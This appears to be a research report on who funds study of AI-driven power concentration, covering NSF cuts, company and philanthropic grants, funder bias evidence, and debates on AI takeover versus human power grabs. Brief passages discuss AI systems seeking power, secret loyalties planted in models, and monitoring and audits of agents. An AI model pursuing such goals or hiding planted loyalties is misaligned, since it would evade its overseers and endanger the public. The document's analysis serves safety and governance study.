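The social science directorate of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). Cuts to this funding began in 2025. Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants, reports that NSF terminated 320 of the directorate's grants, worth $91 million, though a company blog is a weak source for such a figure. By February 2026 NSF had archived the web page for its social science dissertation grants, and the DC Sociological Society's *NSF ends social science dissertation research grants* (2026) describes this as an apparent end to the programme.

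In April the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposed closing the directorate in the financial year that began on 1 October. The directorate's budget would fall from $150 million in the 2025 plan to zero, while AI would get $655 million across the agency. Existing grants would continue only if they matched the administration's priorities, such as behavioural and cognitive science.

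Congress sets the final budget, and it largely rejected similar cuts the year before, as FABBS, a federation of scientific societies, points out in *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). But Congress has usually left NSF to divide the money among its directorates. For 2026, it directed that no directorate should lose more than 5% compared with 2024 (quoted in Eos, 2026). Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the social sciences lost 40% anyway, although the research account as a whole was exactly the same size in both years. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that NSF had also withheld about a fifth of its main research budget.

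New grants fell faster than the budget. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the directorate had made 38 awards that financial year by 5 July 2026, compared with an average of 357 by the same point in 2021–2024. By late August it had made 84, about 11% of the usual number. The DC Sociological Society's *Renewed call for action on NSF Social Sciences* (2026) quotes *Nature*'s finding that political science, economics and sociology had received no new awards. The few awards NSF did make were mainly for AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making.

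COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) reports that in August NSF also made political science, public policy, international relations, and law and social science ineligible for its graduate fellowships. These fields study how courts, legislatures and other countries restrain a government. In *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026), an NSF spokesperson says the directorate "has not been shut down". A former programme director says the agency had frozen hiring there and wasn't replacing staff whose terms ended, so it would struggle to award grants quickly even if the money came back.

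Researchers and faculty sued the National Science Foundation (NSF) on 9 November over the closure of its social science directorate. They claim that the agency broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets rules for how US federal agencies make decisions, by deciding on the closure unilaterally (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). A victory could keep the directorate open, but it wouldn't determine which studies get funded.

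Some of the losses would be hard to reverse. The American Economic Association's *The Future of NSF Support for Economic Research* (2026) lists both NSF-funded work on how AI affects jobs and a survey that has followed American families since 1968. If such a survey misses several years, researchers can't go back and collect the missing data. Testing whether automation weakens people's bargaining power or political influence will require measurements from before and after the change.

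The American cuts also show that governments have their own conflict of interest as funders. A government can cut funding for research on government power as easily as a company can decline to pay for research on companies. Independent boards are one protection, but Widder reports that the members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, lost their posts in April.

The European Research Council, which has about €16 billion for 2021–2027, is better insulated from outside pressure because applicants choose their own topics and a council of scientists sets its strategy. A starting grant of up to €1.5 million over five years could support a small team studying AI companies, if the team works in the EU or an associated country. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, which covers AI's effects on infrastructure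 and society as well as the models themselves.

### Company money

In June 2026, Anthropic announced the largest new source of money, along with policy proposals in case AI sharply raises unemployment (Euronews, *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs*, 2026). Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. That is more than NSF planned to spend on its whole social science directorate in 2025, although the agenda doesn't set a period for spending it.

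Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support between 7 and 40 projects. NSF's directorate normally made several hundred awards a year. Anthropic won't make grants below $1 million, because it found in an earlier programme that it couldn't manage many small ones. Universities, research institutes and non-profits that have run large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own behalf.

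The fund has five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how workers retrain and change jobs, income support for people who lose work, ways to give people a stake in AI-driven growth, and public investment such as jobs in schools and libraries. The research on giving people a stake is the most relevant to concentrated power. It could include trials of publicly funded investment accounts, dividends from AI companies, and comparisons of taxes on profits, compute or automation. The results would bear on the argument that people could live on income from shares if wages collapsed. Some of the income trials would also measure civic participation.

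None of the priorities concerns regulators, audits, lobbying or how AI companies govern themselves. Anthropic welcomes other proposals but says it is more likely to fund those that match its priorities. The minimum grant excludes many studies of oversight regardless of merit. A political scientist who wanted to interview 100 officials about regulatory capture might need $200,000, and would have to add $800,000 of work to qualify.

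OpenAI's programme is much smaller. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses, that share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for the company's models. Each project gets an average of about $71,000 in cash for six months of work. Most deal with subjects such as tax, benefits, energy and health care. One, at Yonsei University, will test whether AI can help assess how well South Korea's National Assembly carries out oversight. Another will define uncontrolled self-improvement by AI systems, identify its warning signs, and plan how companies and governments would respond. No project examines OpenAI's own governance or its influence on policy.

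Companies also hire social scientists. Anthropic announced three founding appointments at its in-house institute. Anton Korinek, who wrote *Concentrating Intelligence* with Vipra, is on leave from the University of Virginia to study how transformative AI affects the economy. Matt Botvinick, a fellow at Yale Law School, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, connects the economic research to model training. OpenAI had appointed Aaron Chatterji, a Duke University professor, as its first chief economist in 2024.

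In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and the economist Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, including at Stanford and the University of Texas. They warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Both turned down jobs at the labs, and their testimony can't show how many others accepted. But a single departure can matter in a small field, where a parliament that wants an independent witness on AI and market power may have only a dozen people to ask. A professor who leaves also stops training students.

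### Philanthropic money

The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects on AI-driven power concentration, usually $100,000 to $500,000 each, and asked outside experts to review the proposals. It chose 13 projects and describes nine of them, two of which are journalism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and the military, while CalMatters and The Markup are extending a public tool to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. Their records could help economists test whether market power leads to political power.

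Other grants pay for an index of how AI assists authoritarian rule, forecasts of how power could become permanently fixed, and a review of laws on mass surveillance. The Institute for Security and Technology and LawAI are working out when American agencies should consider national security in antitrust cases against AI companies. Three of the nine projects are mainly technical, including one on safeguards that users can't easily remove from open-weight models.

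This funder has preferences too, and warned that it probably wouldn't support proposals that dismissed the growth in AI's capabilities or simply extended existing measures against concentration. A legal historian who thought ordinary antitrust enforcement needed only more staff would have had a hard time getting a grant.

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten founding partners, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations. The MacArthur Foundation expects it to lead to more than $500 million in new spending over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* details the first $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, whose grant is for work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The other $3 million supports a project that will bring people together in libraries to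 discuss how communities could direct the use of AI. The coalition also promised a $10 million open call.

MacArthur separately announced $10 million, including $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics. Much of Humanity AI's $500 million pays for advocacy, journalism and public events, and its subjects include education and the arts, so only a fraction will go to research on concentrated power.

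### Money and people in technical safety

The best-known large funder of technical safety research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million through one call for technical work, ten times the maximum for the Future of Life Institute's call.

| Programme | Total | Size of grants | Main subject |
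|---|---|---|---|
| NSF social science directorate (2025 plan) | $150 million a year | Hundreds of awards in a normal year | All social and behavioural science |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Mostly $5–30 million | Work, income and ownership |
| OpenAI's policy grants | $1 million, plus credits | $71,000 on average | Economic policy and resilience |
| Future of Life Institute's call | Up to $4 million | Mostly $100,000–500,000 | Power concentration |
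| Humanity AI's first pooled grants | $8 million | Mostly $500,000 | AI and the public interest |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | About $40 million | Varied | Technical safety research |

*The programmes run for different lengths of time, so the totals are only a rough comparison.*

Governments and companies also fund technical work. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) from OpenAI. OpenAI gave this technical fund more than seven times the cash it later divided among its 14 policy projects. Frontier AI companies also pay their own safety teams, but don't publish budgets that would allow a comparison.

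The gap in staff is similar. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the growth of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related non-technical work such as policy. 80,000 Hours knows of only "a few dozen people" working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. If "a few dozen" means 40, technical safety has 15 times as many people.

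That ratio makes the subject look more neglected than it is. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, many people in universities, governments and courts work on concentrated power in general, and its count leaves out an antitrust lawyer who sues a cloud company. Still, judging by that count, very few people probably have the time to work out how older knowledge about coups, monopolies or courts applies when machines do most of the work.

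Both fields depend on a small number of donors. Coefficient Giving has been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety. A researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic may therefore have to apply to people who have profited from its success, although their investments don't prove that they influenced any grant.

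### The objection to company funding

In September 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans argued in the New York Times that company money would steer social science away from the public interest. Farrell (2026) summarises the argument in *How should social science think about AI?*. Modern social science grew out of the need to understand the upheavals of the industrial revolution, and the information it produced helped people respond. AI creates the same need, but public money is disappearing while companies build their own social science programmes. The three argue that AI companies "are more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it".

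The objection applies even if no one falsifies a result. Farrell accepts that some people at the companies care about the public interest, but thinks their idea of it is unusual. Speaking only for himself, he also suspects that senior people want research that will make an unpopular technology easier to accept.

Anthropic's five priorities partly fit this description, because they all concern how society can adapt to AI that companies will continue to develop. But an economist with no company ties might also begin with unemployment, so we can't infer a motive from the choice of subjects. The agenda also includes taxes that could cost Anthropic a great deal. A better test would be whether a company pays for research that might recommend limits on its own power, and there is little sign of that in Anthropic's priorities or OpenAI's list of projects.

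Defenders of company funding can argue that little money is available from other sources. The argument is strong for American economists in 2026, when NSF has made no new awards in economics and a large trial of income support costs millions of dollars. It is weaker for research on oversight, because legal analysis, interviews and historical cases are inexpensive. Even $4 million from a foundation can pay for a dozen such projects.

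Another reply is that only the companies have the necessary data. Anthropic's institute promises to report candidly on what it learns from Anthropic's data. But a company that controls the data also influences what outsiders know to ask for.

During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from Meta, published their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the research was sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", partly because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. In 2024, other researchers showed that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed around the election to show less unreliable news. One of the experiments had used the changed feed as its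 baseline, so its results may not apply to the feed that people usually saw.

The third reply is that grant holders can publish whatever they find. OpenAI invites its grantees to challenge its assumptions, and Anthropic wants partners who will share results publicly at key stages. This freedom protects the findings, but funders still have most of the influence over which questions are studied. Anthropic's $200 million is 50 times the size of the Future of Life Institute's call. If both spent all of this money on excellent research, legislators would have a great deal of evidence on how to retrain workers and very little on how to inspect AI companies.

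### Evidence on funders' influence

Medicine offers the best evidence that sponsors affect results. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined many comparisons of drug and device studies in a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, so a careful reader of a single paper might not notice anything wrong. Sponsors can influence results in less visible ways, such as comparing their drug with a weak alternative.

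Economists may respond to an employer in much the same way. In 2021 Brian Fabo and colleagues compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Central banks' own economists found larger benefits than academics did, and those who found larger effects on output later had better careers. Central bankers may understand the policy better, but that makes it harder to explain the link with careers. Economists at an AI company are in a closely similar position when they study the effects of its products.

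Evidence suggests that funders also influence which subjects researchers study. A 2018 review of 36 studies by Alice Fabbri and colleagues found that companies tend to draw health research towards products they can sell and away from other questions that matter for public health. For AI, the evidence mostly shows which researchers receive company money, not what they would have studied without it. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2021 that, at four leading universities, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

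The comparison with medicine is limited, because a drug company that sponsors a trial of its product gains directly if the trial succeeds, whereas Anthropic gains little if one retraining scheme works better than another. Bias in such results is therefore less likely than in a drug trial. It would be much more likely in a study of whether Anthropic's models cause unemployment, or whether a licensing law for AI would do more harm than good.

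### Safeguards

A pooled fund can separate the people who give the money from those who choose the projects. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked air pollution to early death. The reanalysis confirmed the link, a result that was unwelcome to the vehicle makers.

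Pooling research money doesn't help if all the donors want the same answer. American tobacco companies ran a joint research council and used it for decades to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A fund for research on AI companies would need donors besides those companies, and a board that the companies couldn't dismiss. If it also covered governments' use of AI, it would need some money from outside government.

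The American Economic Association's journals require authors to disclose support from interested parties of at least $10,000 over three years, including help in kind such as access to data. Readers can then take this support into account, but they may not know how much to discount the paper. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't adjust enough. Disclosure rules also don't cover researchers who have taken no money from a company but hope to work there.

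Unwelcome results are harder to hide when researchers register a protocol, which means publishing their methods and main measure before they collect data. Suppose a company pays for 20 trials of a retraining scheme that doesn't work. At the usual 5% threshold, about one trial will seem to show an effect by chance. If the company publicises only that one, the scheme looks successful, but a public register would also list the other 19. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that, among large, publicly funded American heart-disease trials, 17 of 30 reported a benefit before registration became standard in 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

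Registration would suit the large randomised trials that Anthropic wants to fund. It is less useful for a legal argument or a study of past coups, because the evidence usually exists before the research begins. It also can't correct a funder's choice of questions.

Legal rights to data would make researchers less dependent on companies' goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The researchers choose the question, and a public regulator decides on the request. A similar right to data from frontier AI companies would let outsiders study records that the companies now share only when they wish.

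Anthropic could also correct the imbalance in its fund by giving 5% of it to an independent board to fund research on AI companies' power, with no minimum grant size. That would be $10 million, enough for 33 projects of $300,000 each.

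## Disagreements about what to study first

An independent board with $10 million for research on AI companies' power would have to choose between projects. Researchers disagree about which problems are most urgent, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how soon AI could replace most workers. They also disagree about values, such as how much weight to give future generations.

### Human misuse of power or AI takeover

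80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by their size, by how few people work on them and by how much extra work would help. It currently ranks AI systems that gain power for themselves first and people who use AI to seize power second. For years its profile on AI mainly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced in 2025 that the organisation had added AI-enabled power grabs. 80,000 Hours is fairly sure that its ranking is wrong in places.

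People who fear AI takeover most may even see concentrated power as protection. A sole developer would have no rivals and so less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers couldn't go to war with each other. And if only one organisation had the most dangerous models, terrorists couldn't use them to make biological weapons.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, treaties and better alignment could reduce these dangers without a dictator. It adds that there would first be a struggle over who became the sole power, and rivals who feared losing everything might take greater risks with AI. Many safeguards, such as alignment audits, work against both dangers. Security at AI companies concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of the technology, but it also makes it harder for insiders to plant secret loyalties, and 80,000 Hours expects that benefit to be larger.

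One of the two outcomes might also be worse than the other. A human ruler could let everyone live in luxury, and a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours finds these arguments weak because people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a secure ruler would face no penalty for breaking promises. An AI-run government could also preserve a dictator's values long after the dictator died.

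Someone who accepts the ranking might still advise the next researcher to work on the second problem. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other AI risks. If each doubling of the number of people working on a problem removes the same fraction of the danger, one more person among 1,000 achieves a twenty-fifth as much as one more among 40. AI takeover would then have to be 25 times as important to justify working on it instead. The choice also depends on skills, because an expert in machine learning may be of little use on emergency powers.

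Alignment audits could provide some evidence about what to study first. The case for studying human misuse would be stronger if auditors began to find loyalties that someone had planted in models, and the case for studying AI takeover would be stronger if they found models pursuing goals that nobody had chosen. Finding neither would be weak evidence, because current audits miss so much.

Researchers who study human misuse also disagree with one another. Hadshar reports in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some worry mainly about people who deliberately seize power, and others about economic forces that favour a few people who may not be seeking it. Those who expect a deliberate seizure disagree about whether a company's chief executive or a head of state is more likely to attempt it. The answer affects how closely governments should supervise AI companies.

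### Corporate power today or extreme cases later

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the best-known accounts of AI risk, which concern technical bias or human extinction, often have little connection with people's material lives. It would rather study how companies use AI to set wages and prices, how data centres affect local water supplies and electricity bills, and how governments use AI to justify cutting public services.

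This approach lets people measure the harm and do something about it. According to the institute, local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in data centre construction. It adds that opposition to data centres crosses party lines in the United States, where both free-market and progressive groups object to the tax breaks. Extreme concentration of power would also have to grow out of the ordinary kind, so a company that never became dominant would find it much harder to take over a government.

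The AI industry's importance to household savings may already protect it. AI Now Institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* says that AI companies accounted for over 80% of American stock market gains in 2025, and that shares make up nearly 30% of households' net worth. A 20% fall in share prices would reduce that net worth by about 6%. Politicians who want to avoid such a loss have a reason to treat AI companies gently, regardless of how much those companies spend on lobbying.

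Researchers who focus on extreme cases object that today's methods of resistance depend on human labour. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. They succeeded because the studios needed scripts. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide to the subject, argues that workers have been able to demand political participation in return for their labour. If AI replaced that labour, owners would lose nothing when workers went on strike.

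That is also an argument for acting now, while workers can still bargain. A contract or law may outlast the bargaining power that produced it, as the right to vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. But rules that work only if the government is willing to enforce them may not last long if officials no longer need the people those rules protect.

The two groups could share much of their research, including work on lobbying, market power and whistleblowers. They differ most on subjects such as automated armies, which have not yet harmed anyone researchers could interview, and wage-setting software, which may matter little if few people still earn wages. One test would be to follow unions in occupations where AI already does much of the work. If translators or programmers kept winning good terms even as employers needed fewer workers, today's methods would look more durable than the pessimists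 expect.

### How unusual AI is

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it helped with at most 3.5% of working hours, and use has grown since then.

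Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, not minds with aims of their own. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracy, which also let people use knowledge that others have gathered. Farrell describes AI as the latest of many shocks in a long industrial revolution, and scorns commentators who trade estimates of the probability of doom. But he also finds existing social science inadequate. He cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who complained that the social sciences were still preoccupied with the worries of the nineteenth century, when they began, and argued that they should study large historical processes more ambitiously.

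Other researchers expect transformative AI soon, and recent progress supports their view. METR, which tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The comparable figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in around 22 months. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

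*The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for AI that outperforms most people at a broad range of tasks moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, the date in the same survey was 2116.

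Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about adoption, so rapid progress in capabilities doesn't refute it. The argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules change slowly. It is much weaker for the AI companies, which can adopt their own models at once and already use them to write most of their code. A coup would require only one army, or part of one, to adopt AI quickly, whereas a government would stop needing its taxpayers only after AI had spread through most of the economy. Someone who expects slow adoption therefore has good reason to worry less about the loss of tax revenue from workers, but not much less about a seizure of power.

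The best place to test these views is inside the AI companies. If models took over most of the research and progress accelerated sharply, the comparison with electricity would fail in the most important case. It would be more plausible if progress stayed steady because experiments still took months or good ideas remained scarce. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models, asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain.

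AI could concentrate power even if it is a normal technology. Print and bureaucracy changed who ruled whom, though neither had goals of its own.

### Jobs or power in economics

Economists have mostly studied AI as a threat to jobs, according to *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* This focus makes sense because governments already collect data on wages and employment, and because losing a job harms people whether or not anyone seizes power. Three research agendas differ in how much they cover politics.

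| Agenda | Place of political power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2 of 16 questions in the draft | Whether economic power will end up with a few companies or countries |
| Siegmann | Several themes in the chapter on governance | How the public could influence AI development |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Central to the whole agenda | How AI affects the relative power of individuals and nations |

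The draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has seven questions on growth, work and income. Its discussion of power starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners could never gather everything that shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers know about their own work. AI might gather and process much of that knowledge, which would remove a practical limit on centralised decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that a central system could make better economic decisions and still reduce people's freedom. They kept the subject in the later version.

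Siegmann asks more directly political questions. For example, if a company built a system far better than human experts at strategy and persuasion, should it release the system, give it to a state or give it to the United Nations? The 2023 agenda also covers when society should ban a type of AI, how to enforce rules on states that reject them, and the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to donate a large share of any exceptionally large profits. Most of these questions still have no method for answering them.

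*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and colleagues), the book from the 2024 NBER conference, covers regulation, military power and political identity. One chapter, by Martin Beraja and Noam Yuchtman, covers society, work and property rights together.

Research on jobs may be of limited use without research on power. Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles output to 200 but cuts the workers' income to 30, so that owners receive 170. A tax that moved 50 from owners to workers would leave workers with 80 and owners with 120, both more than they had before AI. Economists often reason this way. A standard theorem states that, under ideal conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting markets work. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative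 AI?* objects that people who gained power from AI could use it to resist the redistribution. Labour economists can estimate how large the tax should be, but someone also has to study whether the owners could block it.

Knowledge about AI's effect on jobs is also not well settled. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, shows that current models differ widely on which occupations and industries are vulnerable. It also argues that the heavy investment AI requires has concentrated capital and increased the technology industry's interest in regulatory capture.

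The most useful missing evidence is how concentrated a market must be before concentration and political influence begin to reinforce each other. If this happens only in near-monopolies, economists have time to study jobs first, but if it happens while several companies still compete, delaying research on concentrated power could be a serious mistake. Company funding makes that delay more likely because most of the new money goes to research on work and income.

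### One developer, many developers or a halt

Supporters of a single project argue that some concentration may be unavoidable. If advanced AI could design cheap weapons that nobody could defend against, someone would have to stop others from building such AI, which would require the authority to monitor chips everywhere and shut down illegal projects. A few systems under broad political control, for instance through an elected legislature, might then be safer than giving everyone a system of their own. Siegmann raises the possibility of an international body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

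A national project could have different aims. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The programme was meant to win a race with China, but it could speed up that race and put the resulting AI under one government's control.

80,000 Hours prefers to share the best AI capabilities widely when this is safe. Otherwise, it suggests giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. It also favours data centres in democracies besides the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, because one theft or one bad leader could make the whole arrangement fail. Siegmann notes that going as far as open-source release could reduce inequality but make misuse easier.

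How much sharing is safe depends largely on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose each organisation with an unrestricted model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.3% a year with three organisations and 63% with 1,000. But if wide access improved defences enough to cut each organisation's chance to 0.001%, the total for 1,000 would be only about 1%. Sharing with 1,000 organisations would then be safer than having a single developer with a 5% chance per year of seizing power. Without the better defences, it would be far more dangerous. Researchers could begin to measure whether AI favours defenders in computer security, where both sides already use the same models.

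A halt to development would postpone the choice. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. While the ban held, nobody could use superintelligence to seize power, and legislatures and courts would have time to prepare.

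A ban on superintelligence could come too late, because less capable AI might already be enough to concentrate power dangerously. Software that can run a surveillance agency or a fleet of armed drones doesn't have to surpass people at everything. A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban, proposed in a 2025 book that an authority monitor anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. That authority would need inspectors in every country and the power to act against governments, so it would need oversight too.

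Governments could combine these positions by halting work on the most capable systems, allowing wide access to weaker ones and dividing control of the inspectors among several countries. Much of the disagreement is about which models count as dangerous and who should decide. Technical tests can help only with the first question.

### Whether research on power grabs could help someone attempt one

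80,000 Hours warns that work on concentrated power could backfire. Detailed research might give ambitious people ideas or provoke opposition from those who stand to gain. If people believed that others were preparing to seize power, some might try to seize it first. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now rather than work on it directly. It also recommends less provocative language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

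One argument for detailed accounts of what could go wrong is that people close to power often understand its weaknesses already, while legislators and voters may not. Funders also have trouble judging projects without such accounts. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, written as a practical handbook, has been available since 1968. It has certainly helped scholars, though it is hard to tell whether it has helped any plotter.

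Computer security offers a partial solution. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing, so that the maker can fix it. A weakness in a military chain of command is harder to handle this way because fixing it may take years, and the officials warned privately may be the people most able to exploit it.

It makes sense to choose work that is hard to misuse. 80,000 Hours considers transparency rules and alignment audits safer subjects than detailed descriptions of threats. Researchers can explain publicly that an automated army needs several independent commanders without publishing a plan for defeating a particular army. Banning threat scenarios entirely would go too far, because nobody can design a safeguard without some idea of what it has to stop.

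### What experts say when asked to rank priorities

The results of expert surveys depend heavily on who answers and what the list contains, which can limit their use in settling some of these disputes. In *Expert Survey*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. Respondents rated the importance and tractability of the areas they knew from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of 25.

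| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |

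*The five highest scores, and one lower-ranked area that is closely related to secret loyalties.*

The exact order of the areas means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to sixth if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. The preference for practical tests over theory is more reliable because it appears across many areas. Detecting modified models, which four people rated, scored low more because of doubt about what $10 million could achieve in two years than because of doubt about the value of the work.

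O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance, policy and research on how technology and society affect each other out of their survey. Of the 43 participants who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. The survey therefore can't be used to rank audits above antitrust law, which participants couldn't vote for. Participants did raise one question of power, suggesting that funders of AI agent monitoring should prefer methods that governments don't directly control.

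A broader panel ranked concentrated power much higher. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to name the three AI risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 at 18% if organisations and governments took no new precautions, about the same as for misaligned AI. Assuming practical precautions, they put it at 11% for power centralization and 9% for misalignment. One participant said that the companies developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, and that it would be hard to reverse this with technical measures alone.

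These figures don't show that power deserves more research than alignment. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% estimate runs from about 12% to 25%, and the category is broad. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and 79% of them were from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues asked how serious each danger was, but not which precautions would work or how much they would cost.

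Economists, lawyers and political scientists could fill the gap by answering O'Brien and colleagues' question for their own fields, saying what another $10 million over two years could achieve in research on, for example, regulatory capture, emergency powers or the loyalty of automated armies.
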